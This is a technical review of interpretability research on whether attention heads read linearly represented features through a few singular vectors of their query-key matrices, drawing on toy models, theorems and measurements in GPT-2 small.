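The constants matter at the size of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. For 10,000 features with ten present at a time and errors below one half, the construction in the proof needs about 14,700 dimensions. It needs that many to protect against the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions and signs, nine other features at full strength would typically add an error of about 0.11 in 768 dimensions, which a head could probably tolerate.

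A head takes the dot product of each token's vector with fixed singular vectors, so a feature must be readable through these dot products for the head to detect it. The singular vectors act as probe vectors, and a head can detect "cat" perfectly without having a singular vector that points along the storage vector for "cat".

### A family of hypotheses

Lee and colleagues find in their survey that published definitions of the hypothesis conflict. In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a linear direction, so a single counterexample refutes it. Most papers implicitly rely on a weak version, in which only some features are linear directions. This version is almost impossible to refute because one can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features.

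They propose that any claim name four things: the model, the location in the model, the feature, and the distribution of texts on which to evaluate it. They show why the feature matters with a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%, because that description matched how the model stored the board.

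A claim should also state whether the feature is merely decodable at that location or the model actually uses it. Franco and Crovella's condition for name mover (9, 9) would then become a testable claim that, in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, a linear function of a token's vector at the input to layer 9 shows whether the token is a name, and that changing that part of the vector changes where the head attends.

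Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the conflict is about more than wording. They regard the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. If we double the second entry of every activation, as in the earlier example with singular vectors, the second entry of a steering vector must also double, while the second entry of a probe must halve. A steering vector, which we add to activations, and a probe, which we use to read them, are therefore different kinds of object, even though a computer stores each as a list of 768 numbers.

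Yao and colleagues use a study of why chat models refuse requests as their example. In that study, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to activations at its full length, so its length mattered. They also removed the vector's direction from activations, an operation that depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions worked, and Arditi and colleagues reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both results but point out that they support different claims.

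Some statements about attention depend on the choice of coordinates, so they may not describe the model itself. The number of dimensions that a set of features spans stays the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates, but individual singular vectors and their alignment with features can change. The claim that a head reads its features from small subspaces therefore depends less on this choice than the later claim that single singular vectors match single features.

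### What the attention claim assumes

If the query token's vector is $\sum_a f_a w_a$ and the key token's is $\sum_b g_b w_b$, where the $w$'s are feature directions and the $f$'s and $g$'s are strengths, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a\, g_b\,\big(w_a^\top\, \Omega\, w_b\big).$$

The number in parentheses is the head's sensitivity to one pair of features. In their paper on singular vectors, Franco and colleagues call this picture "a minimal, commonly-adopted view of model internals". It still contains four assumptions that could be false.

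*Tokens are sums of features.* The architecture makes the residual stream a sum of component outputs, but it doesn't make those outputs sums of features. Any vector can be written as a sum of other vectors, so the assumption has content only if a feature contributes roughly the same vector wherever it occurs. Suppose "is a name" pointed one way in sentences about shopping and another in sentences about school. A head would then have to cover a separate direction for every kind of sentence, and different singular vector pairs would account for its score each time. One could always calculate the tested subspaces for each token pair, but they would not recur.

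*A linear projection can read the features.* This assumption is nearly true by construction for features that affect where a head attends. With the query token fixed, the score is a linear function of the key token's vector, apart from the divisor in layer normalization. If a head reliably gives names a higher score than other tokens, its score is a linear probe for names. A head cannot test for a feature that no linear projection can read until an earlier component has rewritten it in a readable form. For such a feature, projecting onto the tested subspaces would show a mixture of things rather than the feature an interpreter had in mind.

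*The features of interest to a head are nearly orthogonal to one another.* Franco and Crovella take this idea from earlier work on superposition, which argued that a model can crowd its features together overall and still keep those that belong to one correlated set nearly perpendicular. To see what happens otherwise, return to "cat" and "happy" at 37 degrees. Let a head respond with strength 1 when "cat" in the query token meets a feature $p$ in the key token, and with strength 1 when "happy" meets $q$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular unit vectors. It should ignore the other two combinations. The matrix that does this is

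$$\Omega = b_{\text{cat}}\,p^\top + b_{\text{happy}}\,q^\top,$$

with the two probe vectors from before. Its singular values are about 2.24 and 0.75, and its query-side singular vectors are about $(0.32, -0.95)$ and $(0.95, 0.32)$. Neither matches a feature or a probe. When "cat" meets $p$, each singular vector pair contributes 0.5 to the score. When "happy" meets $p$, the contributions are −0.5 and 0.5, and they cancel.

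This head discriminates perfectly, and the plane it reads is exactly the plane of the two features. But its singular vectors can't be interpreted individually, and the number of large terms also increases. If the features were perpendicular and the two strengths were different, each singular vector would match one feature. So a head could still test for low-dimensional subspaces if features weren't nearly orthogonal, but it would be harder to find out what each test is for.

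The measurement can also fail when the variables a head represents fill the head's dimensions. Lee and colleagues, who developed the contrastive covariance method, trained small attention heads on a retrieval task with two hidden variables of known dimension. The method recovered the dimensions of both variables only when they summed to less than the head dimension.

*The head responds to specific pairs of features.* In the formula, this means few of the sensitivities $w_a^\top\Omega\,w_b$ are large. The linear representation hypothesis does not imply this condition, because it describes how features are represented in the residual stream, not how a head uses them. Every feature could have its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and a head could still compare all of them at once, as the duplicate-token head (3, 0) appears to do.

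### Evidence from probes and steering

Researchers have found linear representations of many features. In studies surveyed by Lee and colleagues, linear probes on LLaMA-2 and Pythia recover the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Strengthening one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet makes the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a "truth direction" along which a simple probe separates true from false statements across varied topics and datasets.

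A probe can succeed on a feature that the model ignores, or pick up a correlated property instead. Steering is better evidence that the model uses a feature, because it changes the model's output. But a steering vector added to the residual stream can act through any later component, so a successful intervention does not show that an attention head read the feature.

More recently, researchers have studied when linear structure appears. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried to use a linear map to predict a model's representation of an object from its representation of the subject, such as a capital from its country. According to the survey, this worked in GPT-J and OLMo 7B for relations whose subjects and objects often occur together in the training data, but failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied six behaviors, including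 refusal and sycophancy, and found that both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

Statistical tests are rarer. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings align more strongly with attributes such as gender and occupation than with shuffled versions of those attributes. This rules out chance, but a representation can be more linear than a shuffled control and still be only partly linear.

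There is also a theoretical reason to think such findings are not accidents of a single training run. *Beyond the Black Box* reports a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, if models produce the same distribution of outputs, either all of them have a linear property of this kind or none do. But models that differ in size or training do not have the same outputs, so the theorem does not show that a result from GPT-2 small holds for a current model.

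This is good evidence that language models represent many features linearly, mostly in the middle layers, but it doesn't show that they represent all features that way. The attention claim requires only that the features that determine a given head's attention be represented linearly in that head's input.

### Unreliable steering

Steering often fails, and some researchers see this as evidence against linear representation. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behavior and personality. To make a steering vector, the study subtracts the model's activations for answers that do not show a behavior from those for answers that do, then averages the differences. Earlier work had found that such vectors work well for some behaviors but not others, and sometimes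 have the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions.

Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were better separated along the steering vector. Braun argues that steering fails where a single direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behavior.

The correlations fit that explanation, but they also fit a milder one, in which a personality trait involves several linear features that occur in different proportions in different questions. An average over the questions would then be a poor match for any single question. The results are evidence against the idea that every behavior a person can name has its own direction. They are weaker evidence about narrow features such as "this token is a name", the kind that matters for IOI.

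### Circular features and why the claim can survive them

Circles are the clearest counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a single direction. Engels and colleagues searched for them by grouping similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and looking at the shape of the activations each group reconstructs. In three of the groups from GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a score for being irreducibly two-dimensional.

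To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10, so it evidently cannot use them for this task.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the days of the week formed a circle. They moved the activation to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation at that token. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the point's angle around the circle. These tests show that the models compute with the circle, though they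 measured answers, not attention. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports similar curved structure for months, letters and ages.

These results refute the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is one direction. They are compatible with the attention claim because a circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional subspace. Engels and colleagues call their features linear in this sense.

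Suppose the days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at $(1, 0)$. Tuesday and Sunday both have the coordinate 0.62 on the first axis, so a head could not tell them apart from that axis alone. With both coordinates, all seven days are distinct. A head that only had to favor Tuesday could use a single direction, the one that points at Tuesday, because Tuesday projects onto it at 1, Monday and Wednesday at 0.62, and the other four days at negative values. A head that had to compare the days in two tokens would need the whole plane for both the query and the key, which is still only two of its 64 singular vector pairs.

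The circle does weaken the stronger claim that singular vectors match features one to one. If a head reads the plane with two equal singular values, any two perpendicular directions in the plane can be its singular vectors, so neither direction has a meaning of its own. Someone interpreting the head would have to study the two together.

### Failures the claim would not survive

Not every curved feature fits in a small subspace. A curve is one-dimensional in that one number locates a point on it, but it can wind through many dimensions of the surrounding space. Suppose a model represented a person's age from 1 to 50 with 50 perpendicular directions, moving smoothly from each to the next as the age increased. A head that attended to people aged 30 could still use one direction, but a head that matched people of the same age would need about 50 dimensions, which is not low-dimensional. The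 attention claim therefore depends on how many dimensions the feature spans, or at least how many of them the head has to read, and not on how many quantities the feature expresses.

A feature can also occupy a small subspace and still be unreadable. Csordás and colleagues (2024, included in the survey by Lee and colleagues) found an example in small recurrent networks, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time and updates a single vector. These networks marked each position in a sequence by magnitude instead of giving it its own directions, which produced nested layers like those of an onion.

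A two-token version shows why this would be fatal. Suppose token A contributes the vector $(1, 0)$ in first position and $(0.1, 0)$ in second position, while token B contributes $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. The four possible sequences are then four points in a plane:

| Sequence | Vector | Is A in second position? |
|---|---|---|
| A A | (1.1, 0) | yes |
| B A | (0.1, 1) | yes |
| A B | (1, 0.1) | no |
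| B B | (0, 1.1) | no |

A head that tested for "A in second position" would need a direction along which both sequences with A second score higher than both sequences without it. No such direction exists, because ranking B A above A B requires giving more weight to the second coordinate than to the first, and ranking A A above A B requires the opposite. The two dimensions still contain all the information, and a nonlinear decoder could recover it by finding the large component first and subtracting it, but an attention head cannot do this.

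If transformers stored the features that guide attention in this way, projecting a token onto a head's tested subspaces would not isolate any of those features. The only concentric code among the survey's counterexamples comes from a recurrent network. Most of the transformer counterexamples are circles and spirals. A spiral is a circle with one extra direction, so it needs only about three dimensions.

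## Why training would align a head's singular vectors with features

### The best matrix for one pair of vectors

Nothing in the architecture makes a head's singular vectors line up with the features in its input, so if they do line up, training must be the cause. Franco and Crovella gave a first explanation in 2024, based on a short lemma about matrices. Fix two vectors $x$ and $y$, and consider the rank-one matrices $D$ with a Frobenius norm of 1, which means that the squares of the entries sum to 1. The one that makes $x^\top D y$ largest is

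$$D = \frac{x}{\|x\|}\,\frac{y^\top}{\|y\|}.$$

This holds because $x^\top D y$ multiplies each entry of $D$ by the matching entry of $xy^\top$ and adds the results. It is therefore the dot product of the two matrices treated as vectors, and for a fixed Frobenius norm of $D$, it is largest when $D$ is a positive multiple of $xy^\top$. The argument doesn't restrict the rank of $D$, so no matrix of the same norm, whatever its rank, gives a larger value.

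Suppose a head must give a high score to the pair $x$ and $y$, and training penalizes large weights. The QK matrix with the smallest weights that does this has a single pair of singular vectors, pointing along $x$ and $y$. Franco and Crovella suggest that training could build one such term of $\Omega$ for each pair that matters, with a singular value that reflects the pair's importance. This works if the $x$'s are perpendicular to one another and so are the $y$'s, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular. If they are only nearly perpendicular, Franco and Crovella expect each $x$ or $y$ to be a combination of a few singular vectors.

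The lemma covers only the tokens a head should score highly, but the head also has to give low scores to the wrong tokens. The lemma is also about whole vectors, whereas a token's vector is a sum of many features, most of which don't matter to the head. Franco and Crovella use the linear representation hypothesis to move from vectors to features, but they don't show that training would separate the relevant features from the rest.

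### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so we can't check directly whether singular vectors match them. Franco and colleagues therefore built a small model in which the features are known. They added one attention head to an autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues had used in 2022 to study superposition.

The autoencoder has $N$ features, and each feature $i$ has a trainable vector $w_i$ with $D$ entries. In any given token, each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a feature that is present has a random strength $f_i$ between 0 and 1. The token is the sum

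$$r = \sum_i f_i\, w_i = Wf,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the feature vectors. The network then tries to recover the strengths from the token as $f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top r + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The squared error $\|f - f'\|^2$ is the reconstruction loss.

The added head computes scores $r^\top\Omega\, s_j$ between a query token $r$ and several key tokens $s_j$. The experimenters specify what these scores should be with a table of numbers $T$:

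$$\text{target}(r, s) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{(r)} f_j^{(s)}.$$

An entry $T_{ij}$ is the amount by which the score should rise when feature $i$ is in the query token and feature $j$ is in the key token. Softmax turns the head's scores and the target scores into attention weights, and the attention loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{attn}}.$$

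The features and the head's weights train together, so each can adjust to the other.

The experimenters fill in only a few entries of $T$, so they have decided in advance that the head should respond to only a few feature pairs. The model can therefore show how a head would carry out such a task, but not that heads in language models have such tasks.

### Singular vectors lock on and features turn perpendicular

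Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed 10 pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. The features were spread evenly across the space, meaning that $WW^\top$ was a multiple of the identity matrix.

Franco and colleagues then added a head that was supposed to attend when feature 0 was in the query token and feature 1 was in the key token. After training, only one singular value was large. Its query-side singular vector pointed along $w_0$, and its key-side singular vector along $w_1$. The two features had also become perpendicular to the other 18, which were left in the remaining 8 dimensions.

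Their intuitive explanation for the alignment, unlike the 2024 lemma, also covers the wrong tokens. The head needs $w_0^\top\Omega\, w_1$ to be large, which pulls $\Omega\, w_1$ toward $w_0$. It needs $w_i^\top\Omega\, w_1$ to be small for every other feature $i$, so nothing pulls $\Omega\, w_1$ in those directions. By the same reasoning, $\Omega^\top w_0$ ends up pointing along $w_1$. Applying $\Omega$ to $w_1$ and then $\Omega^\top$ to the result therefore gives a multiple of $w_1$, which is the defining property of a key-side singular vector.

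A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs of interest. The pairs' target scores fell in steps of one from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the target scores.

The researchers tracked how the alignment developed during a run with 20 features in 10 dimensions and four pairs of interest. The singular vectors aligned with features one at a time, in order of their effect on the attention loss. The top query-side singular vector reached its final position at around step 1,500, while the feature it matched had barely moved. The next singular vector kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly aligned with it. In general, the singular vectors moved first and the features followed. By step 10,000, all four pairs had aligned.

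Mathematical studies of attention training describe similar stages. The attention score depends on the product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the gradient of each matrix is proportional to the other. When both are tiny, they amplify each other, and they grow fastest along the top singular direction of the matrix that governs their growth. According to *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), if that matrix has a unique largest singular value, the normalized query and key matrices both tend toward rank one. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes long plateaus in which the weights stay near a low-dimensional arrangement, each ending when the weights move abruptly in a new direction. Both analyses assume very small initial weights, and neither examines whether the directions match features.

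The toy result held when Franco and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ over two orders of magnitude, the number of features from 10 to 30, and the head dimension from 10 down to 4. It also held across several context lengths and five random seeds. Alignment broke down only when $p$ fell to around 0.04. Below that, they explain, a given feature pair occurs too seldom to affect training much. By default $p$ was 0.52, so an average token contained about 10 of the 20 features. Features of language are usually much rarer than that, although a language model also trains on far more tokens.

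I would be slower to generalize from the perpendicular features.

The toy model has one head, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 heads that all read from the same 768 dimensions. In the larger toy run, if all 40 features of interest are perpendicular to everything else, they take up 40 of the 50 dimensions, and the other 60 features have to share the remaining 10. If each head in GPT-2 small had just three feature pairs of its own, there would be 864 features of interest, more than the 768 dimensions. Real heads must therefore share features or work with features that aren't perpendicular.

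### Theorem 1 and what its proof assumes

Franco and colleagues also prove three theorems about simplified versions of the model. Theorem 1 holds the features fixed and lets the head's weights vary. The query tokens are sums of unit vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the key tokens are sums of unit vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and only the pair $(x_1, y_1)$ is of interest. The theorem uses the matrices

$$\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_Y = \sum_i y_i y_i^\top,$$

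which record how crowded each direction is with features.

Ideally, $x_i^\top\Omega\, y_j$ would be 1 for the pair of interest and 0 for every other pair. With more features than dimensions, no matrix can generally achieve this. Franco and colleagues take as their target the matrix

$$\Omega_T = \alpha\,(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1)^\top,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the overall strength. With $\alpha = 1$, this is the matrix that comes closest to the ideal in total squared error. They call a head with this matrix the teacher, and train a student head to reproduce the teacher's attention weights. Theorem 1 states that the student's loss has exactly one minimum, at $\Omega = \Omega_T$.

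The proof has four steps:

1. The cross-entropy is lowest only if the student's attention weights equal the teacher's on essentially every input.
2. Two sets of scores give the same softmax weights only if they differ by a constant. Subtracting the first key token's score removes the constant, which leaves $r^\top(\Omega - \Omega_T)(s_j - s_1) = 0$ for every key token $s_j$.
3. Multiplying by $r$ on the left and by $(s_j - s_1)^\top$ on the right, then averaging over inputs and adding up the key tokens, gives $\Sigma_r\,(\Omega - \Omega_T)\,\Sigma_\Delta = 0$. Here $\Sigma_r$ describes how query tokens vary, and $\Sigma_\Delta$ how differences between key tokens vary.
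4. The features span the whole space and occur independently, so both kinds of vector vary in every direction. Both matrices are then invertible, and $\Omega - \Omega_T$ has to be zero.

The trained head's singular vectors therefore point along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$, which are the features corrected for their covariance. If the features are spread evenly, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity, so the correction changes only the length and the singular vectors point exactly along the features.

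The earlier example of "cat" at $(1, 0)$ and "happy" at $(0.8, 0.6)$ shows what the correction does when the spread is uneven. For these two features,

$$\Sigma_X = \begin{pmatrix} 1.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_X^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-\tfrac{4}{3}\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the probe that returned 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A head that tests for "cat" would have a singular vector along this probe, 53 degrees from the direction in which the model stores "cat".

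The theorem is weaker evidence for low-dimensional tests than it may seem, because it assumes a teacher of rank one. None of the four steps uses that assumption, so the same proof would show that a student recovers a teacher of rank 2 or rank 50, provided its head dimension is large enough. The theorem shows that training can recover a rule of this form and gives the resulting singular vectors, but it doesn't show that real tasks require such a rule. It also locates the minimum of the loss without proving that gradient descent on separate query and key matrices will reach it.

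The experiments are stronger in this respect because their target scores came from the true feature strengths, not from a rank-one matrix acting on tokens. The head still ended up with one large singular value for one pair of interest. But the table $T$ limited the task to a few pairs.

Theorem 1 partly supports the original claim about subspaces, because its solution has rank one no matter how unevenly the features are spread. A head can therefore detect one feature pair using one direction on each side, even when neither direction matches a feature.

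### How even the spread has to be

Theorem 2 asks how far the singular vectors can stray when the spread is only approximately even. It writes

$$\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X), \qquad \Sigma_Y = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_Y),$$

where $E_X$ and $E_Y$ measure the departure from an even spread. Let $e_X$ and $e_Y$ be their sizes, meaning the most that each can stretch a vector of length one. The theorem requires both to be below 1/2. With $\tau = 4e_Xe_Y + 2e_X + 2e_Y$ and $\tau < 1$, the angle between each top singular vector and its feature satisfies

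$$\sin(\text{angle}) < \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

In practice, both sizes must be much smaller than 1/2 for the bound to be useful. If both are 0.05, it guarantees an angle below about 15 degrees. If both are 0.1, it guarantees only an angle below 52 degrees, and above roughly 0.11 it guarantees nothing, because the right-hand side exceeds 1. "Cat" and "happy" alone give a size of 0.8, which is far above that limit.

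To estimate $E_X$ in a real model, Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoder dictionaries for GPT-2 small as a stand-in for its features. Each layer's dictionary has 24,576 entries in a 768-dimensional space. $E_X$ ranged from 10 to 55, depending on the layer. At 55, a single direction in that space accounts for about 7% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.13% under an even spread. The measured values are at least 90 times too large for the bound to be informative. Dictionary entries may not be the model's true features, but a better stand-in would have to reduce $E_X$ by at least that factor to change this.

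The researchers reply that alignment can hold under far more unevenness than the bound allows. To test this, they froze the toy model's features and trained only the head. They started with an exactly even arrangement of 20 features in 10 dimensions, with the eight features of interest perpendicular to one another and to the rest. Then they stretched every feature along one random direction, by amounts that covered the range found in GPT-2, and repeated this for five random directions. Even near the top of the range, the mean cosine similarity between the features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

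A score of 0.75 is better than chance, but even a random direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.61, on average, with the closest of the toy head's singular vectors. This baseline is high because the head has 10 singular vectors on each side, which form a complete set of perpendicular axes for the 10-dimensional space. The same score would be much further above chance in GPT-2, where a head has only 64 singular vectors in 768 dimensions and a random direction would not be close to any of them. The test is also mild, because it stretches only one direction at a time and starts with the features of interest already perpendicular. A real dictionary may be crowded in many directions at once.

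The same experiment supports Theorem 1 more directly. Multiplying a singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ should undo the correction and recover the feature, and this significantly improved the alignment. For a real model, this step requires an estimate of $\Sigma_X$, and hence some knowledge of the features. That makes the method less appealing, because it was supposed to need only the head's weights and one run of the model.

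Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may align with directions that are overrepresented among the features, rather than with any particular feature. But they point out that features found through singular vectors are often interpretable, which suggests that many singular vectors are not of this kind.

### When interference helps

Theorem 3 concerns the other half of the toy result, in which features become perpendicular. It fixes the head and lets the features move. There are two query features and two key features, and the first pair already matches the head's top singular vectors. The loss for the second pair is its attention loss plus a penalty for overlap between the two key features:

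$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(y_2^\top y_1)^2.$$

If some $y_2$ perpendicular to $y_1$ achieves the lowest possible attention loss, then the optimal $y_2$ must be perpendicular to $y_1$, because any overlap would add a penalty without lowering the attention loss. If requiring $y_2$ to be perpendicular raises the minimum attention loss by $c$, the overlap at the optimum is at most $\sqrt{2c/\lambda}$.

The theorem assumes that overlap is harmful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this can be false when features are correlated. They trained autoencoders of the same basic form on Wikipedia passages, using the presence or absence of 10,000 common words as features. Words that tend to occur together ended up with overlapping vectors. For example, the vectors for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, so the presence of "December" helps the network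 reconstruct "Christmas".

Related words formed clusters when the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their explanation is that keeping $d$ features separate requires weights with a total squared size of about $d$, whereas projecting the data onto its $m$ main directions of variation requires only $m$. Weight decay therefore favors overlap that follows the correlations in the data.

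The even spread in the toy model of attention is thus partly a result of drawing the features independently. Text is full of correlations, so one would expect GPT-2's dictionaries to be uneven, as they are. Training might still push apart the features a head uses, since confusing them would raise the head's attention loss, but the toy runs with independent features don't test this.

### Weight decay as another route to few directions

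There is a separate reason to expect heads to use few directions, and it doesn't require a rank-one teacher. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, study what weight decay does to a product of two matrices. For a head's query and key matrices,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|W_Q\|^2 + \|W_K\|^2\big) \;\ge\; \sum_k \sigma_k,$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the QK matrix and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The sum on the right is the nuclear norm. The two sides are equal when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are balanced in the sense that $W_QW_Q^\top = W_KW_K^\top$. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that every local minimum of the penalized loss is balanced. They also prove that, in an idealized continuous version of training, the gap between the two sides shrinks exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. Weight decay on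 the separate matrices soon acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product.

Such a penalty removes weak directions altogether. In a two-layer linear network that Kobayashi and colleagues solve exactly, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value and sets to zero any that would become negative. With a penalty of 0.5, singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 would become 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. With one matrix instead of a product of two, the same penalty would shrink all five by a third and eliminate none.

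A related bias can arise without an explicit penalty. For a one-layer attention model, *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) reports that training the query and key matrices separately implicitly minimizes the nuclear norm of their product. Training the combined matrix minimizes its Frobenius norm, which doesn't favor low rank in the same way.

These results supply the penalty on large weights that the 2024 argument assumed. They also raise the possibility that heads might use few directions because of how people train them, whether or not the task requires it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of attention matrices in language models, and saw signs of the effect in the published weights of LLaMA 2. In some cases, setting weight decay for the attention layers separately from the rest of the model improved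 performance.

Low rank limits how many directions a head has available, but it doesn't imply that they match features. Even a head with 64 strong singular values could use only three of them for any one token pair. In the language model Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that the largest terms in a score often belong to small singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't be the whole explanation.

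### More feature pairs than dimensions

Everything so far assumes that a head has at least as many dimensions as feature pairs it responds to. A QK matrix of rank 64 has only 64 singular vector pairs, so if a head responds to 100 feature pairs, they can't each have their own singular vector pair.

Franco and colleagues tried this in the toy model with a head dimension of 5 and between 5 and 10 feature pairs of interest. The most important feature pairs each had their own singular vector pair, and the least important ones shared the weakest singular vector pairs. The same happened with a head dimension of 10 and up to 20 feature pairs. Sharing causes errors. If "he" should attend to names and closing brackets should attend to opening brackets, and both feature pairs share one singular vector pair, then "he" in the query token will also raise the score of an opening bracket. But most singular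 vectors still matched a single feature, so a person interpreting this head would make mistakes mainly on its weakest directions.

Franco and Crovella had suggested in 2024 that a head could recognize more subspaces than its rank if each feature were a combination of a few singular vectors. For instance, there are 41,664 ways to choose three singular vectors out of 64. Two features that share a singular vector would interfere only partly. The toy model put its surplus features on one direction instead of learning such combinations.

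Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, calculates how much a head can store if it spreads each relation over all its dimensions. Suppose each of $m$ items should attend to one particular other item. Each item gets a random code of $d_k$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. Its key is its own code, and its query is the code of the item it should attend to. A correct match then scores exactly $d_k$, while a wrong match's score is a sum of random signs, typically within about $\sqrt{d_k}$ of zero. In a head with 64 dimensions, a correct match scores 64 and a wrong one typically scores within about 8 of zero. If the items' vectors don't overlap, a head dimension proportional to $\log m$ is enough to distinguish all $m$ relations.

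A head built this way would be efficient, but it would not be aligned like the head in the toy model. For a correct match, none of the singular vector terms is negative, and the score is spread over all of them, so no small subset would account for it. The need for capacity therefore works against alignment, because a head with one feature pair per singular vector can handle at most 64 pairs, while a head with random codes can handle many more.

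Overlap between the items' vectors makes the job harder. When $m$ items share $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions and $m$ is much larger, each item's vector partly resembles the others, and the resulting noise grows with the number of items a head serves. In Adler's construction, a single head needs a dimension of at least about

$$\Big(\frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}}\Big)^2\log m,$$

whereas splitting the items among $m/d_{\text{model}}$ heads brings the total across all heads down to about

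$$\frac{m}{d_{\text{model}}}\log m.$$

This is a reason to have many small heads even when each token needs to attend to only one other token. Adler notes that the single-head figure applies to this construction, not to every possible design.

Trained heads showed the same advantage. Adler trained a one-layer transformer on 6,144 common tokens with GPT-2's token vectors held fixed. The model had to learn an arbitrary partner for each token and then use it to look up an answer in the prompt. It was nearly perfectly accurate when 512 key dimensions were split among several heads. With a single head of 512 dimensions, accuracy plateaued at around 81%, and some runs failed completely. The successful models stored about 12 relations per key dimension, far more than one pair per singular vector.

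Whether language models face the same pressure depends on what their heads have to relate. Adler's partners are arbitrary, so no shared feature can summarize them, and each relation has to be stored separately. A name mover doesn't need a separate relation for "Mary", "John" and every other name if they all share a feature that marks them as names. One feature pair can then replace thousands of token pairs, and alignment takes up little capacity. The case for alignment is therefore much stronger for heads that apply a few general rules than for heads that memorize many specific associations.

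Adding more heads doesn't remove every limit either. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* proves that one full-rank head can represent a function based on finding a token's nearest neighbor, and that low rank severely restricts attention on this task even with very many heads.

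## How few directions real heads use

If trained heads behave like the toy model, their attention should come from a few large terms. Franco and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the toy head, which has 10 singular vector pairs. When a token pair contained only one feature pair of interest, a single term supplied nearly all of the relative attention by the end of training. More terms were large when two such feature pairs were present, and the contributions were spread out when there were none. Each term was also larger when its features were stronger in the input.

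Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but anyone with its weights can compute the 64 terms and count the large ones.

### Counts in GPT-2 small

Franco and Crovella ran GPT-2 small on 256 IOI prompts of 14 to 20 tokens, built from 15 templates and 106 names. They defined a head as "firing" when it put more than half of a query token's attention on one key token. For each firing, they applied the signal-and-noise rule described earlier, which usually kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms and often only two or three.

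In one case, S-inhibition head (8, 6) gave a token pair a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 0.83. About six terms made up the score, and the head consistently used the same ones across the 256 prompts. Previous-token head (4, 11) relied mainly on a single term. Name mover (9, 9) used 12 singular vector pairs that each appeared in at least 100 of its firings, though not necessarily together. Duplicate-token head (3, 0), unlike the others, used a broad range of terms.

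The IOI prompts could have been unusually simple, so Franco and Crovella repeated the count on ordinary text and again found small numbers. They used the first 21 tokens of each of the first 256 passages in The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models.

They also looked at the same four heads when the heads were not firing. Each head again had a small, consistent set of large terms, but the set was completely different. This suggests that the recurring terms depend on what is in the two tokens, rather than on some large component that all the residual-stream vectors in a given layer may share. A singular vector that pointed along such a component would produce a large term for almost any pair of tokens, so that term should appear whether or not the head is firing.

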